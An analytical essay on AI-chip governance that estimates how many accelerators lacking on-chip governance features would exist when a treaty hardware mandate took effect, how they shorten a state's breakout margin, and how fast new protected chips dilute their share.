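# Existing AI chips without governance features as a route to treaty breakout, and how fast it closes

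## Why chips made before a rule matter to an AI agreement

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence rely on controlling hardware. Training an advanced AI model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which governments can count and track, unlike data or software. From an agreed day (the mandate date), a hardware rule would require every new chip of the relevant kind to have a mechanism that reports or limits what its owner does with it. Chips made before that day would lack this mechanism, so a state that decided to break the agreement could immediately use them for forbidden work. The value of that option depends on how many old chips the state holds, how long they last and how fast newer chips surpass them.

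### Accelerators and governance features

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Since chips differ widely in speed, it helps to count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second.

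Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model near the limit of current ability, would take far too long on one accelerator, so developers split the work among many accelerators joined by fast connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale, and reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Yet AI accelerators made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in the 2025 paper. A handful of companies design and make them,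 so a rule applied at the factory could reach nearly all the new ones.

A governance feature is hardware or firmware, in or around a chip, that verifies, reports or limits how people use the chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes an early version, in which a security module would stop a chip from working unless its owner held an up-to-date licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three linked reports, sets out a more ambitious design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

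A flexHEG adds a "guarantee processor" to an accelerator and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the instructions and data passing in either direction. It signs statements about that traffic with a private key. It can also combine statements from many devices into one claim, for instance that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the private key, so the device can no longer sign statements. Designers can also have the system blow a large number of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

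How much governance features would slow a cheating state depends on whether they are set to only verify computations or also enforce rules. With verification only, the owner can still run any computation, and a state that openly quits the agreement can stop supplying proofs. If rules are enforced, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden computations, so the owner has to break the device before running them.

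### Breakout and the time left to respond

Breakout is a party's use of its chips, openly or in secret, for AI development that the agreement forbids. Breakout time runs from the start of that use until the party has the forbidden result, such as a trained model above the agreed size. The breakout margin is the breakout time minus the time the other parties need to detect the breakout and respond, perhaps by restarting their own programmes. If the margin is negative, the response comes too late. Where chips have governance features, defeat time also matters. This is how long the party needs to disable those features on enough protected accelerators (those made with the required feature) to use them freely.

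Suppose a forbidden training run needs 600,000 H100e-months of computing, equal to 600,000 H100s running for one month. A state owns 900,000 H100e of protected chips and 100,000 H100e of legacy chips, which were made without the feature before the mandate date. Its engineers need 12 months to defeat the locks, after which all the protected chips become usable at once. The other parties need four months to detect the breach and three more to respond.

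The legacy chips finish the run by themselves in six months. The response takes seven, so the margin is minus one month. Without any legacy chips the state would spend 12 months on the locks and then about three weeks on the run, which leaves the others a margin of 5.7 months. Now let the chip designers double the defeat time:

| Legacy stock (H100e) | Margin, 12-month defeat time | Margin, 24-month defeat time |
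|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1.0 months | −1.0 months |
| 50,000 | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 25,000 | 5.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 0 | 5.7 months | 17.7 months |

The better lock adds no time to breakout with the two larger stocks of old chips, but almost a year with the two smaller ones. A lock can delay breakout only until the old chips could have finished the job alone. These figures are invented, and they tend to overstate what the old chips could do, because a real state might struggle to join all its legacy hardware into one efficient cluster.

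Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a similar comparison in a model of two countries that pause AI development together. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only when

D + ℓ < T,

where D is the delay before detection, ℓ the delay before the leader restarts, and T the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. (A scheduled end to the pause can rescue the leader sooner.) In Gan's illustrative calibration both countries go on installing chips during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months, so T shrinks: 12 months at the start, 8.61 after a year, 5.74 after two. A breach that begins at month 12 and comes to light ten months later has already succeeded. Gan's cheating state has no locks to defeat, however, and every chip it adds brings the finish closer. A hardware mandate would put the new chips behind a lock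 and leave only the legacy stock available from the first day.

Legacy chips also save a state construction time if they already run commercial work in a finished data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside an agreement that has enough chips but has only begun to build facilities for them. The fastest frontier data centre to date took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months.

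A head start of a few months may determine whether cheating looks worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models the choice as a game between two powers, in which continued cooperation is worth 1. A state that defects first has an expected payoff of U × (1 − p) × q, where U is the value of winning the race that follows, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, defection is better than cooperation only if q exceeds 0.74. Quick detection keeps q close to one half, but a large stock of unlocked chips would raise it for the side that has them.

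If both sides hold old chips, the effect is less clear, since the injured party can also restart without waiting for anyone to unlock its hardware. Aarne and Petrie argue that in agreements that only verify, where all chips stay unlocked, breaking the agreement first is less attractive because the other side can respond quickly. They add that the same unused capacity, which they call a "compute overhang", could turn the end of such an agreement into an extremely fast and dangerous race. In an agreement that relies on locks, old chips would create a smaller overhang.

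### A gap the designers know about

Aarne and Petrie, who designed flexHEGs, distinguish two ways around their system: tampering with flexHEG devices and using large stockpiles of chips without them. A state could build such a stockpile by making unprotected chips in secret or by gathering legal ones into powerful clusters. They write that even if a mandate covered every relevant data-centre chip from some date, there would be "large quantities of recent, AI-relevant, non-flexHEG chips in existence". A chip made a month before that date may be as fast as one made a month after it.

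One report aims to register chips made before the rule and retrofit some of them. However, an appendix to the report says that almost all the world's computing power would lack the restrictions when restricted devices first appeared, and it treats control of older hardware as infeasible. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless registration means something well short of control. That is probably the right reading, since knowing where a chip is does not stop its owner from using it.

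Petrie and colleagues seem less worried in the first report. They expect that rogue actors will occasionally try to stockpile unprotected chips and that intelligence agencies will catch them in time. That may be true of a terrorist group or a smuggler. But a state that belongs to the agreement doesn't need to collect chips in secret, because it and its companies already own them lawfully, in known data centres.

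If an agreement aims only to show what happens on particular machines in one data centre, chips elsewhere are irrelevant, as Aarne and Petrie note. Existing chips without governance features matter a great deal, however, when the agreement is meant to stop a kind of AI development everywhere. Aarne and Petrie concede that locking chips only in selected data centres adds little in that case, since anyone willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move the work to unlocked chips.

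Chips made before a rule also weaken a treaty's exit clauses. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), expects a departing state to give 12 months' notice and then remove its large chip clusters under international oversight. It also suggests, as an option, that all new chips have locks that need regular approval from several parties, so that the others could let a departing state's licences lapse. Removing the clusters depends on the departing state's cooperation, and a lapsed licence would stop its new chips but not its older ones.

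A software update could lock old chips up to a point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists firmware and software changes as the fastest to deploy, but they rely on whatever limited hardware security a chip already has. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly distinguishes a firmware switch for existing chips, which a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat, from a much stronger design with thousands of small security blocks that only future chips could include. If a state has good engineers and physical possession of the old chips, the updated chips are probably much closer to unlocked than to securely locked.

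Every accelerator sold before the mandate date adds to the legacy stock. The second flexHEG report warned that AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware installed between 2025 and 2030, and concluded that flexHEGs would likely need to be deployed at scale by 2027 or sooner. That timeline now looks out of reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes flexHEG verification as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a closely related feature, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that slow deployment enlarges the pool of chips that are harder to govern.

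### The size of the stock and its share

Three processes make old chips matter less after the mandate date. The first is dilution, in which the old chips' share falls as protected chips are added, even if no old chip is removed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects the ungoverned fraction of computing power to decline this way, with older chips still working during the transition. The second is retirement, as old chips fail or their owners scrap them. This may be slow, since Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports an analyst's view that older chips still find good use and do not depreciate that fast. The third is obsolescence, in which a chip still runs but becomes less useful for the most advanced work. For five modern designs, the research group Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a frontier model.

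Dilution lowers the legacy share, which is the fraction of all installed AI computing capacity that legacy accelerators provide at a given time, but it doesn't change the absolute stock of those accelerators. If the state in the example expands its protected capacity from 900,000 to 9.9 million H100e, its legacy share drops from 10% to 1%. Its 100,000 H100e of legacy chips still finish the same 600,000 H100e-month run in six months, and the other parties are still a month late.

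The share matters if the computing power needed for the forbidden result grows along with everyone's supply. Suppose that after this expansion the state would need a run ten times as large to get a model worth breaking the agreement for. The legacy chips would take 60 months to complete that run. Defeating the locks would be quicker, at about 12.5 months in total, and the margin would be positive again.

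How much older chips matter over time depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. Aarne and Petrie lean towards the view that the main danger moves with the frontier. They expect those with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their stronger models for defence, so governing the frontier as it advances would likely be enough. But they also accept that better algorithms let developers reach any given level of ability with less and less computation. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the same old chips can do more harm each year they keep running, even if they make up a small share of all computing power.

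## How many unprotected chips would exist when a rule took effect

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. No working flexHEG existed, so all of that capacity would have been legacy stock under a treaty requiring one. By the end of 2026 the total is probably above 50 million. Both estimates are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. The margins of error are wide, but the stock grows so fast that the date the rule takes effect changes the amount of legacy stock more than any likely error in the estimates.

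### Counting chips from revenue

Chipmakers seldom disclose how many accelerators they sell. Epoch AI estimates unit sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. That revenue implies about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Press and analyst reports support both prices, depending on the year and on whether the price includes part of the surrounding server.

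Nvidia's own figures provide one good check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Huang's figures amount to roughly 8% more computing capacity than the model's. That is close for an estimate based on reported prices, and it suggests that the count of Nvidia chips is, if anything, slightly low.

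The evidence is weaker for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, because large data centres provide a minimum but there is little other evidence of the total.

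Most of the database's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate. If the world total were equally uncertain, an estimate of 20 million would have a range of 13 to 30 million. The real range is probably narrower, because errors for different chips partly cancel out. They would not cancel if the prices for Nvidia's chips, which make up more than 60% of the total, were all wrong in the same direction.

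The database covers chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but expects this to make little difference while sales grow this quickly. The database leaves out chips from smaller designers and the gaming processors that some AI developers use.

### What an H100e leaves out

The H100e compares chips only by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI rates Google's TPU v7 at 2.3 H100e and Nvidia's H20 at 0.15. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and sold in China. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 data, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 224,000 H100e.

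A chip gets close to its peak speed only if it has enough memory, and fast enough links to neighbouring chips, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Memory and links matter especially for inference, which means running a finished model instead of training one. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, where models carry out tasks as agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

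Newer chips therefore deliver more inference per H100e than older ones, so a legacy stock of 10 million H100e would run fewer AI agents than 10 million H100e of chips made a few years later. H100e is still a reasonable guide to the raw arithmetic available for training, though it doesn't account for how well the chips work together.

### The world total in 2026

The database's first release put the world total above 15 million H100e, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January. The Nvidia data in that release ended in late October 2025 and the Google data in early November. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a total of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The later figure is higher partly because it includes the weeks missing from the first release.

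Between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million were probably running. The upper figure assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, and the lower one assumes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which favours the upper figure. But Nvidia may record a sale to a server manufacturer well before the final customer receives the chips, which favours the lower one. Chips not yet installed would still count as legacy chips under a rule that applied to new production, and a state could install them later.

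Epoch AI's more recent growth rates show the stock tripling in 2025 to 20 million H100e, of which about 13 million was new that year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If sales kept to that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million H100e, bringing the total to 53 million by the end of the year. Li's growth rate of 2.6 would give 52 million, and another year of tripling would give 60 million.

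Broadcom delivered Google TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Its deliveries in that quarter equalled a tenth of all AI chip capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

There are also signs of a slowdown. CNAS wrote in May 2026 that chip production had come to limit the build-out, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. Nvidia recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

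### Where the chips are

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derived these shares mainly from customs records. This works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them cross a border on their way to a data centre.

The American share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing capacity, because it relies on weaker models such as the H20.

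Applying these shares to the stock at the end of 2025 gives the United States about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million. China's figure is less certain. As a rough check, Huawei's chips and the three weakened models that Nvidia sold to China during 2023–2025 (the A800, H800 and H20) add up to about 1.1 million H100e in the January 2026 data. Smuggled chips, older Nvidia chips bought before the export controls and other Chinese brands probably explain much of the gap between this sum and the 2 million estimate. An earlier Epoch AI count of large GPU clusters gave China 15% of their total performance in May 2025. If the same share held for the whole stock, China's figure would be higher, at 3 million H100e.

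So China probably had between 1 and 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even the low end is ten times the legacy stock in the earlier example, where 100,000 H100e was enough to finish a forbidden training run before the other parties could respond.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips. If the US government decided to break an agreement, it could gain access to most of the world's capacity through these five companies.

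The companies that develop the best-known models own much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented. The five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's running capacity. Much of the rest did other work, such as ranking social media posts and adverts.

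An inspector who watched only the leading AI laboratories would therefore miss more than half of the chips. A state could move chips from advertising to a forbidden training run, although the chips' owners would lose revenue and users would notice worse service.

### What a state can seize and connect

National totals can combine computing power that would not be equally available in a breakout. For example, US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on its use. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Leaving it out is also right for a treaty, because rented chips would be of little use in an open breakout. The foreign operator could cut off a Chinese customer on the day a breach came to light. Rented chips might still help with a secret breakout.

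The reverse applies to chips that an American company keeps in a foreign data centre. The company owns them, but the host government controls the police and the power grid. If the host broke the agreement, those chips would count toward its breakout stock, and the United States would probably lose them.

Some chips are within reach but not yet usable. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100e, so these chips alone would equal perhaps a third of China's stock at the end of 2025. To train a model on them, someone would first have to put them in servers and find the electricity and cooling to run them.

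The other limit is that a very large training run needs chips joined by fast links, and a country's chips are usually spread over many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Even if the Chinese government took over every accelerator in the country, it would not have a single cluster close to the size of 2 million H100e.

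Scattered chips can still run many copies of a finished model, or many small experiments side by side. Epoch AI found that most of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs. A state could run the experiments at its scattered sites and reserve its best cluster for the final run.

A state's breakout stock can be written as

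B = S × a × c,

where S is the legacy capacity on its territory, a is the fraction it can seize, and c is the fraction of the seized chips that it can power and connect well enough for the forbidden work. Suppose S is 2 million H100e for China, a is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then B is 800,000 H100e. The two fractions are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of either. For work that needs no fast links, c could be close to one.

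### What a year of delay adds

If the world stock keeps multiplying by a factor g each year, a mandate that takes effect t years after the end of 2025 leaves a legacy stock of

L = 20 million × gᵗ.

If g is 3, the stock triples with each year of delay and grows by nearly 10% with each month. The table compares this with two slower paths. In one, annual sales of capacity grow 2.5-fold each year, as they have since 2024. In the other, the total stock doubles each year, the low end of the range that Epoch AI considers consistent with current spending growth.

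| Mandate takes effect | Stock doubles each year | Annual sales grow 2.5-fold | Stock triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 40 million H100e | 53 million | 60 million |
| 1 January 2028 | 80 million | 137 million | 180 million |
| 1 January 2029 | 160 million | 345 million | 540 million |

On the middle path, delaying the rule from 2027 to 2029 would multiply the legacy stock by 6.5. If China kept a tenth of the total, its stock would grow from about 5 million H100e in 2027 to 14 million in 2028 and 34 million in 2029. That share could easily change, since it depends on US export policy and on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

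The largest figures for 2029 are hard to believe. The most efficient chip in the January 2026 data draws about 410 watts per H100e. At that rate, 540 million H100e would draw around 220 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment typically double a data centre's demand. The chips in the first release of the database would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes as around twice the average power consumption of New York City. More efficient chips would reduce the demand, but tripling through 2028 would still need an enormous expansion of the electricity supply, so the column is best read as an upper limit.

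Even on the slowest path, delaying the mandate would leave many more chips unprotected, and a delay of months could matter as much as a large error in Epoch AI's count. If the stock triples each year, a true starting stock 50% larger than the estimate has the same effect as a mandate that comes about four and a half months late. Diplomats could spend that long negotiating a single disputed clause.

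Fast growth also means that most of the legacy stock would be nearly new. If the stock tripled every year, two-thirds of it would be less than a year old when the mandate took effect, and almost 90% would be less than two years old. Most of the unprotected chips that would exist when a 2029 mandate began have therefore not been made yet.

A mandate at the start of 2027 is no longer realistic for anything like a flexHEG. Work that began now would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, based on the development times Ansari cites for on-chip metering, so the 2029 row of the table is close to a best case. An earlier mandate would have to be limited to simpler features.

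### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon adopt a simpler mandate, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they have not been diverted to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. In mid-November, negotiators were discussing it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's version and compares its deadlines with those of the original May 2025 bill. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording is fairly clear.

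| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Rule for reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
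| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the study supports it | Optional, up to two years after the study | December 2030 |

These are upper limits, and the Commerce Department could move faster. If it used all the time allowed, the stronger mechanisms would become compulsory after four years, if at all. Even if the world's stock of AI chips only doubled each year, it would grow sixteenfold in that time.

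The bill would reach few of the chips already in use. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. An accelerator already running in a data centre in Frankfurt or Dubai would need nothing new as long as it stayed with the same owner. If the owner sold it after the deadline, the rule would probably apply, and an older chip might well be able to comply, because the bill accepts software and even periodic audits as security mechanisms. The duty doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's capacity, or Huawei's chips in China, which no American company exports.

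A chip that fully complied with a location-verification rule would still be unprotected for the purposes of a treaty that limits AI development. Location verification helps regulators work out where a chip is (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). This is useful against smuggling, where the offence is moving the chip, but a state can break out of a treaty without moving its chips. It could start a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, and every location check would return the correct address throughout the run. If the state had openly left the treaty, it could stop answering the checks, and the chips would keep working.

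Knowing where the chips are may shorten the time the other parties need to detect a breakout, but it doesn't lengthen the time a state needs to complete one. A treaty that required limits on use would have to treat chips sold under the Act as legacy chips, along with all chips sold before it.

The bill could still help a later agreement. Rehman points out that it would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Inspectors could then start from that list when counting older chips abroad. However, the record is optional in the March version, and it would not cover chips in American data centres or chips that China makes for itself.

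## How new chips shrink the old chips' share

At recent growth rates, new protected chips would cut the legacy chips' share of the world's AI capacity from 100% on the mandate date to 10% about two and a half years later. If factories kept producing chips but stopped expanding, the same drop would take about 15 years.

### The dilution formula

Let K be the world's AI computing capacity on the mandate date, all of it legacy. Suppose the total grows by a factor g each year, after subtracting old chips that stop working. After t years it is K × gᵗ. If a fraction s of the legacy capacity survives each year, K × sᵗ of it remains. Dividing what remains by the total gives

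legacy share = (s/g)ᵗ.

The table assumes that no old chips fail (s = 1). In practice some do, so for a given g the old chips' share would fall somewhat faster than the table shows.

| Years after the mandate date | Total triples each year | Total grows 2.5-fold | Total grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 20% |
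| 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Time to reach 10% | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |

The share falls by the same factor every year, so going from 10% to 1% takes as long as going from 100% to 10%. With 1.5-fold annual growth, legacy chips would still provide 1% of capacity more than 11 years after the mandate date.

K cancels out of the formula, so with the same growth afterwards, a mandate in 2029 would bring the old chips' share down to 10% as quickly as a mandate in 2027. But if annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, that 10% would amount to 345 million H100e under the 2029 mandate, compared with 53 million under the 2027 one.

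The formula also works for a single country, using that country's own growth rate. Suppose export controls hold one country's capacity to 1.5-fold growth a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Three years after the mandate date, legacy chips would provide 6% of the world's capacity but 30% of that country's. A treaty partner that relied on the world figure would greatly underestimate the country's legacy share.

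An inspector who counted chips rather than capacity would also see the legacy chips' share fall more slowly, because each newer chip does more work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined capacity doubled. Suppose the legacy chips are all H100s and the protected ones are as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at 2.5 H100e each. When the H100s provide 10% of the capacity, they make up 22% of the chips.

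If capacity for running AI agents kept growing at the 4.6-fold annual rate that Li found, legacy chips' share of it would fall faster than the table shows. The share would drop to 10% in about 1.5 years, compared with 2.5 years for raw computing in the middle column. This projection is weakly supported because it relies on only one year of data.

### Volta and Ampere

Nobody has imposed a mandate like this yet, but each new generation of Nvidia chips has reduced the previous generation's share of total computing power in much the same way. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each generation provided in every quarter from 2017 to the end of 2024. It estimated the total from Nvidia's revenue and used a dataset of known clusters to divide it among chip models. Total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5.

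The Volta generation, which first appears in the series in 2017, provided 95% of Nvidia's capacity in the third quarter of 2020. By then Nvidia had almost stopped adding Volta chips, and the next generation, Ampere, was just arriving. Volta's share fell to 12% by the fourth quarter of 2022 and to 2% by the fourth quarter of 2024. Over those last two years, Ampere's share fell from 87% to 21% as Hopper replaced it. The table compares these falls with what the formula predicts when g is 2.3 and s is 1.

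| Generation and period | Share at the start | Predicted share at the end | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, Q3 2020 to Q4 2022 | 95% | 15% | 12% |
| Volta, Q3 2020 to Q4 2024 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Ampere, Q4 2022 to Q4 2024 | 87% | 16% | 21% |
| Ampere, Q2 2023 to Q4 2024 | 82% | 24% | 21% |

The formula is fairly accurate given how simple it is. Its largest error is for the fall in Ampere's share from the end of 2022, partly because Nvidia kept selling Ampere chips for some months after Hopper came out. The prediction is closer when the comparison starts in the second quarter of 2023, after most of those sales. A mandate would end production of unprotected chips on a fixed day, so the formula should fit it better than it fits a gradual change of generations.

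Ampere's share fell sharply, although its absolute capacity hardly changed. That capacity was 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2022, about 8.8 × 10²⁰ in mid-2023 and 8.2 × 10²⁰ at the end of 2024.

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data imply that Hopper chips made up 82% of the Nvidia capacity sold between 2022 and the end of 2024. By late October 2025, their share of all capacity sold since 2022 had fallen to 41%, even though Nvidia had sold almost 800,000 H100e of additional Hopper chips in those ten months. Hopper dropped below half of the total about three years after its introduction, while Epoch AI's earlier rule of thumb was about four years for a chip generation.

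These series test g well but s poorly. Epoch AI assumed that chip lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5, and did not observe old chips leaving service, so the drop in Volta's absolute capacity during 2023 comes from the assumption. Changing the mean to three years or nine left the growth rate at 2.3. The cluster dataset covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's chips, but removing the largest cluster from each quarter changed the growth rate only slightly, to 2.4. Some resold chips probably appear twice in the data, which would make old generations seem to stay in use longer than they do.

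### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

The g in the formula is growth in the total stock of chips, whereas several well-known growth rates describe sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that available computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it fitted that trend to the capacity sold in each quarter. The newer rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 also describes quarterly sales. Growth was much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two rates are compatible, because one year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average about 3.3-fold a year.

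The stock's growth follows from sales in a simple way:

g = 1 + (this year's sales ÷ the stock at the start of the year).

Sales of about 13 million H100e in 2025 roughly tripled the stock, which had been nearly 7 million. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the formula gives stock growth of 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.6-fold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2028. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, because the chips from before the steady period become a negligible part of it. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the 2.5-fold column is therefore the right one for a mandate in the next few years.

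The growth rates of sales and of the stock differ again when sales growth changes. Suppose the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year up to the mandate date, so that sales in the final year equal 60% of the stock. If sales stay at that level, sales growth drops to zero at once, but the stock still grows by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 18% in the fifth.

With flat production, each year adds the same amount of protected capacity, so the legacy share becomes

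legacy share = 1/(1 + a × t),

where a is annual production divided by the legacy stock. This curve is much flatter than the exponential one. With a at 0.6, the share reaches 10% after 15 years and 1% only after 165.

That calculation slightly overstates the time, because it uses the average pace of a year in which sales were growing fast. If factories instead held their pace from the last day before the mandate, a would be about 0.92 and the share would reach 10% in just under ten years.

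Even if spending on chips stays flat, the computing capacity produced each year grows, because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that one dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second of chip performance in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. If that trend lasted, a fixed budget would buy about 40% more capacity each year than the year before.

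| Years after the mandate date | Flat production | Flat spending | Sales grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 54% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 21% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 29% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Time to reach 10% | 15 years | 4.9 years | 2.5 years |

If chips improved by 30% a year, a figure Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the old chips' share would take 5.7 years to fall to 10% under flat spending. Either way, flat spending would dilute the old chips about three times as fast as flat output would.

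### Money limits sales and electricity limits the stock

Growth in sales is roughly growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in what a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by a 1.4-fold improvement in what a dollar buys gives 2.4, close to the observed 2.5-fold growth in sales.

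Spending can't keep rising like that for long. Total AI investment was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to pay for further growth. If their spending grew by only 20% a year, sales of capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and the legacy share would take 3.7 years to fall to 10%.

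A shortage of money reduces how many chips companies can add, but the chips they already have keep running. A shortage of electricity limits how many chips, old and new, can run at the same time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the leading systems used as much power as a medium-sized city. By July 2026, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state.

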